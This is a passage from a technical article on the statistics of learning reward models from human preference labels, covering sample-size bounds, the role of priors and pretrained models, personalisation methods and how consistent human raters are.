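For a reward head, the single layer of weights on top of a language model, with d = 4,096 features, as in LLaMA 7B, and n = 100,000 labels, √(d/n) is 0.20. Requiring 95% confidence barely changes this, since it adds only 3 to the 4,096.

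The bound doesn't specify C, but the Bernstein–von Mises theorem suggests a value. When pairs are nearly tied, each feature contributes 4/n to the average squared error, so the typical error is about 2√(d/n), or 0.40. For a pair that is actually tied, the fitted model would typically predict 60–40 one way or the other. Cutting the error to 0.1 would take 400 labels per feature, or 1.6 million in all. With the 12,288 features of the largest GPT-3, the typical error from 100,000 labels would be 0.70. These figures assume a fit with no prior or early stopping, either of which can reduce the error by holding most of the weights close to their starting values, if those values are roughly right.

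The error is also an average over the pairs in the dataset, so it can be small even when the errors on rare features are large. Suppose the two answers cite different numbers of sources in only 1% of pairs. Then only 1,000 of the developer's 100,000 labels provide information about the value of a citation, and the standard error of that weight is ten times as large as it would be if every pair differed as much as those 1,000 do. A reward model can look accurate on the pairs it was fitted to and still be badly wrong about outputs with many citations.

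Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to rankings of K answers, as used for InstructGPT. They assume that the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on, choosing each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. A developer can fit this model to the rankings directly or, as Ouyang and colleagues did, split each ranking into pairs. Both methods have an error of order √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. With enough data, fitting the rankings directly gives the smaller error.

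### Neural reward models

The true reward may not be linear in the features. Estimating a separate reward for each answer would avoid assuming linearity, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that there are far too few labels for this. Scoring N items separately from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons, while a typical preference dataset has about N/2 comparisons for N answers. Public chatbot leaderboards have many more comparisons per item. One that they cite covered 130 models, with an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each.

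Sun and colleagues instead analyse a neural network that turns an embedding, a fixed list of d numbers describing the prompt and answer, into a reward. They assume that the true reward is an unknown smooth function of the embedding. Let s be a number that increases with the smoothness of the problem. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error in the reward differences is at most of order

n^(−s / (2(s + d))).

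When s is much larger than d, this rate is close to 1/√n. The guarantee weakens quickly as d grows, because a smooth function of many variables can vary in a huge number of ways. The table shows how many times as many labels the bound requires to halve the error when s = 2.

| Numbers in the embedding | Increase in labels needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times |
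| 100 | about 5 × 10³⁰ times |

With 4,096 numbers, the bound guarantees nothing useful unless the reward is extraordinarily smooth. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so real reward models may learn much faster, for example if the reward depends on just a few combinations of the numbers. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit. As in the simpler cases, the bound is loosest for lopsided pairs, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

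### Getting the order right

A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers doesn't need accurate reward differences. The reward model just has to put the answers in the right order, which it does for any pair where the error is smaller than the true difference, or margin. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, build a bound on this idea. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly is at least

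(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

where D is a constant. The complexity term measures how flexible the reward model is, and for simple models it shrinks as labels accumulate. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the test answers. To find it, one looks for the two reward functions that agree most closely on the training comparisons relative to how much they disagree on the test answers. If two functions agree on every training comparison but not on the test answers, connectivity is zero and the bound is empty. For a linear reward, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like Σ. For separate rewards, it depends on the shape of the comparison graph.

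Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, and the root-mean-square error in the reward difference is 0.2. The mean squared error is then 0.04, so at most 4% of pairs can have an error of 1 or more, and the model must order at least 86% of pairs correctly. If the margins were ten times smaller, the same error would not guarantee that the model orders any pair correctly.

Because the bound covers any class of reward functions with bounded values, it guarantees only a squared error of order 1/√n, even for simple classes. Halving the error can therefore take 16 times as many labels, rather than four times as many.

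Pukdee and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on simulated comparisons among 16 items, with true rewards between −1 and 1. Raising the number of comparisons about a thousandfold, from 128 to 131,072, cut the error in the learned reward only from 0.24 to 0.10. Under the 1/√n rule, the error would have fallen 32-fold. Most of the improvement came between 512 and 32,768 comparisons. The rule describes large samples, and 128 comparisons are few for such a network. Imperfect training may also account for some of the remaining error. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the rule for neural networks, even tiny ones.

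They also fitted four linear reward heads to fixed features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on the same set, drawn from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
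| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy differed by up to eight points between datasets with the same number of labels, so the source of the comparisons clearly matters. The evidence that margin and connectivity explain the gap is weaker. The comparison covers only four datasets, the best result came from the one that matched the test, and the dataset with the lowest connectivity did not have the lowest accuracy. The datasets also differ in who supplied the labels.

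### Comparing the best of many answers

Developers can widen the margins by how they build pairs. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs if the judge never makes a mistake. In the simplest case, the developer draws the rejected answer independently. If there are many possible answers, the learned reward for an answer is then close to (N − 1) ln F plus a constant, where F is the share of the model's answers that are no better than that answer.

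If one answer beats 90% of the model's output and another beats 45%, the learned difference in reward is 0.69 for N = 2 and 10.4 for N = 16. The learned reward therefore ranks answers correctly, but the sizes of its differences come from the sampling procedure and don't measure how strongly anyone prefers one answer to the other.

A larger N also reduces connectivity, because nearly every comparison involves one of the best answers and few comparisons distinguish among ordinary ones. In simulations, large values of N did better with few comparisons, but from 8,192 comparisons on, N = 2 was at least as good. With 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On answers to UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, and N = 2 caught up as the data grew but never became more accurate.

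This fourfold reduction in labels may not save human effort, because each label can require many judgements. Pukdee and colleagues, who used a reward model to pick the winners in their experiments, recommend a large N when human labels are scarce. They suggest that a person could find the best of N answers with about log₂ N pairwise judgements, which is four for N = 16. But a knockout tournament with 16 entrants has 15 matches over four rounds, so the 2,048 comparisons would take about 31,000 human judgements, against 8,192 for the ordinary pairs. The method saves human effort only if people can spot the best of many answers at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

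### Language models trained end to end

None of these bounds gives a useful figure when developers train the whole language model on the labels, as they usually do. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features, and they note that InstructGPT differs from their setting in this respect. Sun and colleagues also need a fixed embedding. Counting every parameter as a feature doesn't help, because with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 labels, √(d/n) is about 265, far larger than any realistic reward difference.

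Brunel's theorem doesn't apply to neural networks because their log-likelihood isn't concave in the parameters, and many parameter settings give exactly the same reward function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the reward function unchanged. The Fisher information then has no inverse, and the posterior over parameters can't concentrate in a single normal peak, however well the labels determine the reward.

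The bound of Pukdee and colleagues formally covers a full language model if its rewards are bounded. But a network flexible enough to fit almost any set of labels has a complexity term that barely shrinks at realistic sample sizes. It can also represent pairs of reward functions that agree on nearly all the training comparisons and disagree elsewhere, which pushes connectivity towards zero. Both the complexity term and connectivity are worst-case quantities. Training starts from a pretrained model and often stops after one pass through the data, so it explores only a small part of what the network could represent, and none of these theorems describes that part.

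A developer can still measure a reward model's accuracy directly. If the model picks the rater's choice in 75% of 1,000 new comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 75% ± 2.7 percentage points. This calculation works for any model, regardless of its size or training, but the result applies only to new comparisons from the same source.

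## What the prior supplies when labels are few

A reward model has to score every output, including those that differ in ways no rater has judged. Under Bayes' rule, how it scores those differences depends on the prior. More labels reduce the prior's influence only where they carry information, so the developer relies on the same assumptions everywhere else, no matter how many labels raters provide.

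### Fading and permanent influence in one example

In the earlier example, the rater has weights of 2 for accuracy and −1 for brevity, and the developer keeps comparing an accurate short answer with an inaccurate long one. Suppose the developer starts with independent normal priors on the two weights, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum and the difference of the weights then each have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and learning one does not change the developer's beliefs about the other.

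Each label adds 0.197 to the Fisher information about the sum and nothing to the information about the difference. The prior contributes 1/1.41² = 0.5 to each. After 100 labels, the total for the sum is 20.2, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√20.2, or about 0.22, while the total for the difference is still 0.5.

| Labels | Standard deviation of the sum | Standard deviation of the difference | Standard deviation of the accuracy weight |
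|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The prior on the sum carries as much weight as about two and a half labels, so 100 labels far outweigh it, but no number of these labels outweighs the prior on the difference.

In the last column, the mean weights for accuracy and brevity are both about 0.5, because the prior is the same for the two features and splits the sum equally between them. A developer who looks only at the accuracy weight could mistake its rise from 0, and the drop in its uncertainty, for evidence of how much the rater values accuracy. Even with unlimited labels, the developer predicts that this rater will choose an accurate long answer over an inaccurate short one 50% of the time, although the real rate is 95%.

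The 95% posterior interval for the difference runs from −2.77 to 2.77. This rater's true difference is 3, so the interval excludes it no matter how many labels are collected. The prior is still reasonable, since about one person in 30 drawn from it would have weights at least this far apart.

The prior on the difference is easy to outweigh with labels on the right question. About 11 labels comparing an accurate long answer with an inaccurate short one carry as much information as the prior, even though this rater's answers to that question are very predictable.

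A prior can also make labels seem to settle a question they don't bear on. Suppose the developer thinks accuracy could matter a great deal either way, and gives its weight a standard deviation of 2 while leaving brevity's at 1. Unlimited labels of the original kind fix the sum of the weights at 1, and Bayes' rule assigns 0.8 of it to accuracy and 0.2 to brevity, in proportion to the prior variances. The labels raise the expected difference between the weights from 0 to 0.6 and the prediction for the unasked question from 50% to about 60%, but the prior determines the direction and size of both changes.

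### What happens inside the equivalence class

Economists often work with data that narrow a quantity down to a range and no further. They call such a quantity partially identified, and they call the range the identified set, which for a reward function is the equivalence class. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, give the general result. Write φ for what the data determine, such as the sum of the two weights, and θ for what the developer wants to know, such as the weights themselves. Then

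p(θ, φ | D) ∝ p(θ | φ) × p(φ | D).

The data D appear only in the last factor. As data accumulate, that factor concentrates on the true φ, so nearly all the posterior probability ends up in or near the true set. The factor p(θ | φ), which is part of the prior, divides the probability among the members of the set, and more data doesn't change it.

Liao and Simoni illustrate this with a medical study in which some patients' results are missing. Suppose 80% of patients report back and the treatment worked for 70% of them. The overall success rate is then between 56%, if the treatment failed for all the missing patients, and 76%, if it worked for all of them. A researcher who assumes the missing patients resemble the others gets exactly 70%, while one who considers every success rate among the missing equally likely gets a flat distribution from 56% to 76%. Adding more patients would make the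 estimates of the two ends of the range more precise, but the researchers would still disagree as much as before. The same arithmetic applies when raters decline to answer a fifth of the comparisons.

Liao and Simoni find that, even in large samples, a 95% posterior interval for a partially identified quantity is too narrow to contain the true value 95% of the time. In the medical example, the flat prior gives a 95% interval from 56.5% to 75.5%. If the treatment failed for every missing patient, the true rate is 56%, and with enough patients the interval will exclude it every time.

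Their remedy is to report uncertainty about the set as well as about the quantity. The data determine the two ends of the range, so intervals for the set regain the usual guarantee and don't depend on how the prior divides probability inside it. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) extends this approach to models of choices among a fixed list of options. Tamer and Walker put the prior on the choice probabilities, which the data can determine, and work out the identified set that each possible list of probabilities implies. In the two-feature example, this would mean learning that the rater picks the accurate short answer 73% of the time and reporting every pair of weights that adds up to 1. They prove that the posterior then concentrates around the true set, and that the prior's effect on the set disappears as data accumulate.

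To train a policy on a line of reward functions, a developer needs a rule for choosing among them or guarding against the worst. Reporting the whole line at least separates the raters' information from the developer's assumptions.

### Twenty-nine weights from ten comparisons

Personalisation is a clear case of having few labels, because each user can answer only so many questions. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for it, called Bayesian Pairwise Merging, in *The Missing Coefficients*. They train a set of specialist models, each to score well on one measure, such as readability or factual agreement with a source. They then use a user's comparisons to infer how much that user cares about each measure, and average the specialists' parameters with those weights.

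The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, which fixes the scale of the reward and lets the method estimate the temperature separately. The prior on the weights is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice under these constraints, with the same expected weight for every measure. Its concentration controls how uneven the weights are likely to be. At 1, all combinations are equally likely, and at lower values most of the weight tends to fall on a few measures. Shen and colleagues set the concentration before seeing any labels, at about 0.20 for summaries of radiology reports, 0.25 for image captions and 0.99 for short stories. The prior on the temperature has a median of 2 and puts 95% of its probability between about 0.3 and 14.

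The summary task has 29 weights and therefore 28 free directions, so ten labels leave at least 18 of them without direct evidence. Shen and colleagues prove that the posterior keeps the prior's conditional probabilities for those directions, given the values in the other directions. The weights in those directions can still shift, as the accuracy weight did when the two features had unequal priors.

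Shen and colleagues used language models to play users with different tastes, such as an emergency doctor who wants the urgent finding first or a librarian choosing stories for small children. The same simulated users then judged the results. The table shows how often they preferred the personalised model after 100 comparisons, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Task | Weights to infer | Preferred to equal weights | Preferred to maximum likelihood weights |
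|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 29 | 91.7% | 28.4% |
| Image captions | 21 | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| Short stories | 16 | 64.3% | 43.4% |

The method beat equal weights with as few as ten comparisons in all three tasks. But the last column shows that simulated users usually preferred the output from maximum likelihood weights, which don't use the prior.

The prior did make the weights much steadier. Shen and colleagues fitted each user's weights to three different samples of labels and added up how much each weight changed from one sample to another, a total that can't exceed 2. With 25 comparisons on the story task, the average total was 0.09 with the prior and 1.40 without it. Users probably preferred maximum likelihood because it put most of the weight on a few specialists that often happened to suit them, while the prior kept the weights close to equal, which is safe but bland. The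 weights that describe a person's taste are also not necessarily the best ones for averaging models. On captions, the researchers scored candidate models with the inferred weights, and in 125 of 126 cases a single specialist scored higher than the average built from those weights.

People took little part in these tests. One of the researchers labelled captions in the roles of a picture-book editor and a magazine editor, and preferred the personalised captions to the equal-weight ones in 85% and 92% of decided cases, respectively.

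### Intervals that owe their accuracy to the prior

Bayesian Pairwise Merging also gives an interval for each weight divided by the temperature. In simulations, the 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Coverage this close to 90% is expected even with few labels, because the simulated users' true weights and temperatures came from the method's own prior and their choices followed its Bradley–Terry model.

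If the true value is drawn from the prior and the choice model is right, 90% posterior intervals contain it 90% of the time on average, whatever the prior is and however uninformative the labels are. The test can therefore check the calculation but not whether the prior describes real users. Shen and colleagues make this point by including intervals that ignore the labels.

| Source of the 90% interval | Coverage with 10 comparisons | Average width | Coverage with 25 comparisons | Average width |
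|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 88.9% | 0.176 | 89.2% | 0.191 |
| Prior alone | 89.8% | 0.171 | 89.9% | 0.171 |
| Maximum likelihood, resampled labels | 53.1% | 11.1 | 61.6% | 9.0 |

The intervals from the prior alone did as well as the posterior intervals and were slightly narrower. In further simulations with up to 100 comparisons, the posterior intervals for the weights themselves were still 92% to 100% as wide as the prior intervals.

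A rough calculation explains why they shrank so little. The method rescales each comparison so that the largest difference on any measure is 1. At a temperature of 2, each label then adds at most 0.06 to the information about a weight. In the summary task, the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is equivalent to information of about 200. It would take more than 3,000 labels to add that much. If the user were much more consistent, with a temperature of 0.2, about 33 labels could match the prior.

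The intervals also depend on getting the prior right. When Shen and colleagues doubled the assumed concentration, so that the prior favored more even weights than the simulated users had, coverage for the weights fell to between 71% and 77%. Flipping 15% of the labels at random hardly changed coverage, which stayed between 87% and 91%. When an interval rests mostly on the prior, the labels have little effect on it, whether or not they are correct.

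Ten comparisons can shift the centre of the posterior enough to improve a model without noticeably narrowing the posterior, so the method can make early gains while its intervals are still wide. A developer who saw only the 89% figure might wrongly conclude that ten labels had determined the weights precisely.

### Borrowing from other people's choices

Other people's answers are a better source for a prior than a formula chosen for convenience. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each person has their own weights, drawn from a normal distribution that describes the population. The developer fits the model to everyone's choices at once and learns the population's average weights, how much people differ, and which weights tend to vary together. The fitted distribution becomes the prior for a new user. If earlier users answered questions that the new user hasn't, the prior contains evidence about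 the combinations of weights that the new user's answers don't constrain, though that evidence is about other people.

Suppose earlier raters came in two types. Seventy per cent had weights of (2, −1) for accuracy and brevity, and the rest had weights of (1, 1). If a new rater picks the accurate short answer over the inaccurate long one 73 times out of 100, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that they belong to the first type. The developer can then confidently predict that this rater will choose an accurate long answer over an inaccurate short one 95% of the time, even without asking them to compare such a pair.

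That prediction is right for the rater in the example. But a rater with weights of (0.5, 0.5) would have given the same labels and would choose the long answer half the time. If the earlier raters included nobody like that, the developer would be just as confident and badly wrong. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) state in *Agentic-Priors* that the earlier users must come from the same population as the new one and have done a comparable task, a condition that this example breaks.

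In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use correlations between preferences to decide what an assistant should ask. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Their system learns these patterns from other users' complete preference lists. It then asks a new user five questions, updates its estimates after each answer, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. On medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, the assistant's responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time by the researchers' measure, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask good questions. The simplest version of their system has about 12,000 parameters, while the reinforcement learning system has 8 billion. Most of the improvement came from the learned correlations,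 and choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question per user.

The users in this test were simulated, and their preferences may be more coherent than those of real people. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) uses a method that doesn't require a list of preference dimensions. The method represents a new user as a mixture of earlier users and adjusts the mixture after each comparison. It predicts a choice between two screen designs from how those earlier users judged similar-looking designs.

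A new product has no earlier users to supply a prior, so Arcanjo and colleagues get one from a language model. For a survey of Swiss travellers, they give the model a traveller's short profile and ask how many francs that person would pay to save an hour. An answer of 30 francs means a minute of travel time counts half as much as a franc of cost. They centre a normal prior on the resulting weights and update it as the person makes choices.

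In seven real survey datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards, this prior predicted people's first choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior. Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted hierarchical models to surveys of increasing size to estimate how many users' survey data the language model's prior was equivalent to. It was equivalent to data from about 6 to 40 users when measured by the probability given to people's actual choices, but from at most about six on all but one dataset when measured by how often the top prediction was right. The personal profiles added little on most of the datasets, so the language model mainly supplied knowledge of how people in general make such choices.

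Its uncertainty estimates were much worse. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the plausible range it gave for each quantity about 16-fold to make the ranges usable, so they ended up choosing the spread of the prior themselves. An overconfident prior is worse than a vague one here because it slows learning from the labels that could correct it.

### The pretrained model as an unstated prior

Most reward models start from a pretrained language model, which acts much like an implicit prior. The similarity is close in the two-feature example, where each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the feature difference. If that difference is always (1, 1), every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays at its initial value.

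Training from (0, 0) therefore ends at about (0.5, 0.5), and training from (1.5, −1.5) ends at about (2, −1). Both results fit the labels equally well, but on the question that nobody asked, the first predicts 50% and the second 95%. The starting point has no effect in the direction that the labels inform, and it completely determines the result in the other direction.

Several lines of theory treat a neural network's random starting weights as the basis for a prior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) reinterprets the distribution from which programmers draw those weights as a Bayesian prior. The distribution then describes how strongly one believes in each network before seeing data, rather than how often that network would turn up over many random starts. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) centres its priors on the starting weights and justifies this by arguing that a prior only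 has to be independent of the training data, as random starting weights are. The same argument covers a pretrained model, as long as its training text did not include the raters' labels.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) argues that the data don't inform the great majority of directions in a language model's parameter space, because pretrained models can adapt to new data by changing in relatively few directions. The prior therefore determines the posterior in the uninformed directions.

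### Love and freedom

If pretraining acts as a prior, reward models built on different language models should disagree where the labels are uninformative, even when they are trained on identical labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They first took ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2, and used each to score a long list of one-word answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked about the best thing and half about the worst.

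The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friends"). When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were of medium size by the usual statistical standard. The ten highest-scoring words for the best thing included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

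Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models underneath. Llama gave agency words a higher probability than Gemma did, both after its developers had trained it to follow instructions and in its raw pretrained form. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward function. The formula for the best policy under a penalty, rearranged, gives

r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt,

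so any two language models imply a reward that would turn one into the other. They weighted the logarithm by how likely the models were to use each word, to keep nonsense words from dominating. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama scored "Freedom" above "Love". The gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

Public reward models differ in their data and training as well as their starting points, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of pretraining. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical labels and settings. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. With 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, it narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed.

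They then varied the number of labels, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap shrank as the number of pairs rose, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate it. The choice between the two datasets made little difference. This part of the result looks like a prior whose influence fades slowly as labels are added.

Reward models built on a third starting point, Alibaba's Qwen models, preferred communion words even more strongly than those built on Gemma. During training on about 100,000 pairs from the Skywork data, the gap between Qwen and the others didn't narrow and, if anything, seemed to widen. The experiment can't show whether more labels of the same kind would close the gap or whether such labels contain no information about this preference.

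Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap in public Llama- and Gemma-based reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because the models' developers had deliberately strengthened the prior. They had added a penalty that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues point out that it may have preserved the model's values as well.

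In the training experiments, the ranking of values such as love and freedom still depended largely on the choice of starting model after tens of thousands of ordinary preference labels, which are mostly about which of two long answers is more useful. The experiments tracked answers to a single question, and one-word answers are unlike most of what a chatbot writes. Nobody asked the raters whether love is better than freedom, so there is no correct ranking to show that one of the models is biased.

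### Same text, different random numbers

Llama and Gemma come from different companies and learned from different text, but an earlier experiment showed that much smaller differences in pretraining are enough to make reward models disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order in which the program samples the text. They then turned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

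On new examples from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. For Reddit posts, the largest models picked the summary people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between models. For helpful dialogue, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation 0.6 points. A developer who relied on this test would have had no reason to choose one model over another.

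The reward models disagreed on outputs from a policy optimised for a high score. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. Reward models also gave higher scores to each other's top picks if they shared a pretraining run. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarising policy against one of the reward models, the models' rankings of its outputs diverged further, and they diverged more between models from different pretraining runs.

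Reward models that shared a pretraining run had, in effect, the same prior and were trained on the same labels. Models from different runs had different priors, and the labels removed their disagreement only on the kind of output that raters had compared. Increasing model size did not eliminate the gap.

Eisenstein and colleagues also needed a small explicit prior to make the scores of different reward models comparable. They added a mild penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero, which fixes the free constant for each prompt by convention and doesn't harm training.

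### Where the analogy breaks

A starting model is a single point rather than a distribution like a prior, so gradient descent from it returns one estimate with no measure of uncertainty. In the two-feature example, the Bayesian posterior still has a standard deviation of 1.41 for the difference between the weights, so the developer can see that the labels have not determined it. Repeating the pretraining with new seeds, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, gives some idea of the missing spread. But only the random numbers change between runs, so anything the model learns about love and freedom from the training text as a whole is likely to show up in every run.

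The strength of the starting point in training is also set differently from the strength of a Bayesian prior. Under Bayes' rule, the prior on the sum of the weights was worth two and a half labels, and going through the same 100 labels twice would add nothing. In training, a second pass moves the model further from its starting point even though it adds no evidence. The learning rate, the number of passes and any penalties therefore determine how much of the starting model survives, and developers usually choose them based on benchmark performance.

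Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is at best a partial exception. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* describes it as equivalent to a normal prior, but that prior is centred on zero. When developers retrain all of a language model's weights, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, not back towards their pretrained values. When developers train only a small set of added weights, as Christian and colleagues did, setting those weights to zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so the penalty acts more like a prior centred on that model.

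The clean split between informed and uninformed directions also requires fixed features. When the whole network trains, a label about one pair of answers changes the features, and therefore the scores of answers that differ in other ways. Bayes' rule can produce such side effects too, as it did when the accuracy weight had the wider prior, but their size then depends on the developer's stated beliefs rather than, as in a neural network, on the architecture and the details of training. A gap that widens during training, as Qwen's seemed to, is hard to interpret as evidence gradually overriding a prior.

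A prior over reward functions should express beliefs about what raters want. Pretraining fits a model to predict text, and how often people write something is a poor guide to how much they value it. A prior learned this way may match raters' preferences well on matters that people discuss at length, such as whether an explanation is clear, and badly on others.

A developer can still use the analogy to check how much the choice of base model affects the reward scores. This involves training reward models from several base models on the same labels and comparing their scores on the outputs that matter, which takes far less compute than repeating the pretraining. Outputs whose scores differ widely are worth asking raters about. Similar scores are less informative, because language models trained on much the same internet text may share a prior that none of the labels has tested.

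## How consistent human raters are

The calculations so far treat each label as a random draw, with a probability set by the rater's rewards. The Bradley–Terry model rests on four assumptions about the rater, and each needs a separate test.

| Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The rater has one stable reward function | Ask the same question again later |
| Errors are independent between answers and between raters | Look for drift during a session and for errors that raters share |
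| Preferences are transitive: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Ask about all three pairs, many times each |
| Wording, order and the other options make no difference | Change one of them and keep everything else the same |

### Disagreement that the model predicts

Suppose A's reward is higher than B's by 1, so a rater picks A 73% of the time. Two raters with the same rewards both pick A 53% of the time and both pick B 7% of the time, so they agree on only 61% of such questions. One rater who answers twice, and has forgotten the first answer, also gives the same answer 61% of the time.

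| Reward difference | How often the better answer wins | How often two labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Real agreement rates fall within this range. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports that raters in early feedback projects agreed 73% to 77% of the time on text summaries and 63% of the time on helpful and harmless dialogue. In *TaP* (2025), raters agreed on close to 80% of a sample of 300 prompts. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of raters who could also declare a tie gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 comparisons and picked opposite winners on 4.5%. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers judged pairs from HH-RLHF, the helpful and harmless dataset, and matched the existing labels 56% of the time.

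The Bradley–Terry model predicts a 63% agreement rate if the better answer wins about 75% of the time in every pair. Even a perfect reward model would then contradict about 25% of the labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF contradicted 26% of that dataset's labels, often on ambiguous pairs. Disagreement at this level is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model but doesn't confirm it, because raters with stable but different values would also disagree.

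Whether a developer should want raters to agree depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters are applying the developer's policy or judging a fact. If raters are supposed to represent a varied population, there is no reason to expect them to agree.

### Asking the same question twice

Having raters repeat their own comparisons measures their consistency without the effect of differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when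 they had called it "slightly better".

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will repeat their choice 68% of the time if the better answer wins 80% of the time. It also predicts that they will repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones. The gap between the 74% and 59% repeat rates could still be chance, since they are based on 46 and 29 comparisons. People could also answer "about the same", so some may have switched to a tie rather than reversed their preference.

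One retest can't distinguish a stable rater who makes mistakes from a rater whose tastes changed over the three days, but retests at several intervals could. Once people have forgotten their first answers, chance errors produce the same agreement after a week as after a month, whereas changing tastes make it fall. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recommends repeating questions to check how diligent a rater is. Under some conditions this works better than comparing the rater with an expert, because it doesn't count their differences of opinion as errors.

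Wu tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. After choosing between two chatbot answers, participants had to explain their choice on a page that was supposed to show only the chosen answer. In 200 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants did not object in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

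This shows that people keep poor track of choices they have just made. It doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again, because nobody repeated a comparison. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapped photographs of faces influenced people's later choices. If the same happens to raters, a mistake on one question can affect the answer to the next, so their errors are not independent.

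### Similar prompts, different scores

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't reflect real preferences at all. They searched two datasets for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms, they scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

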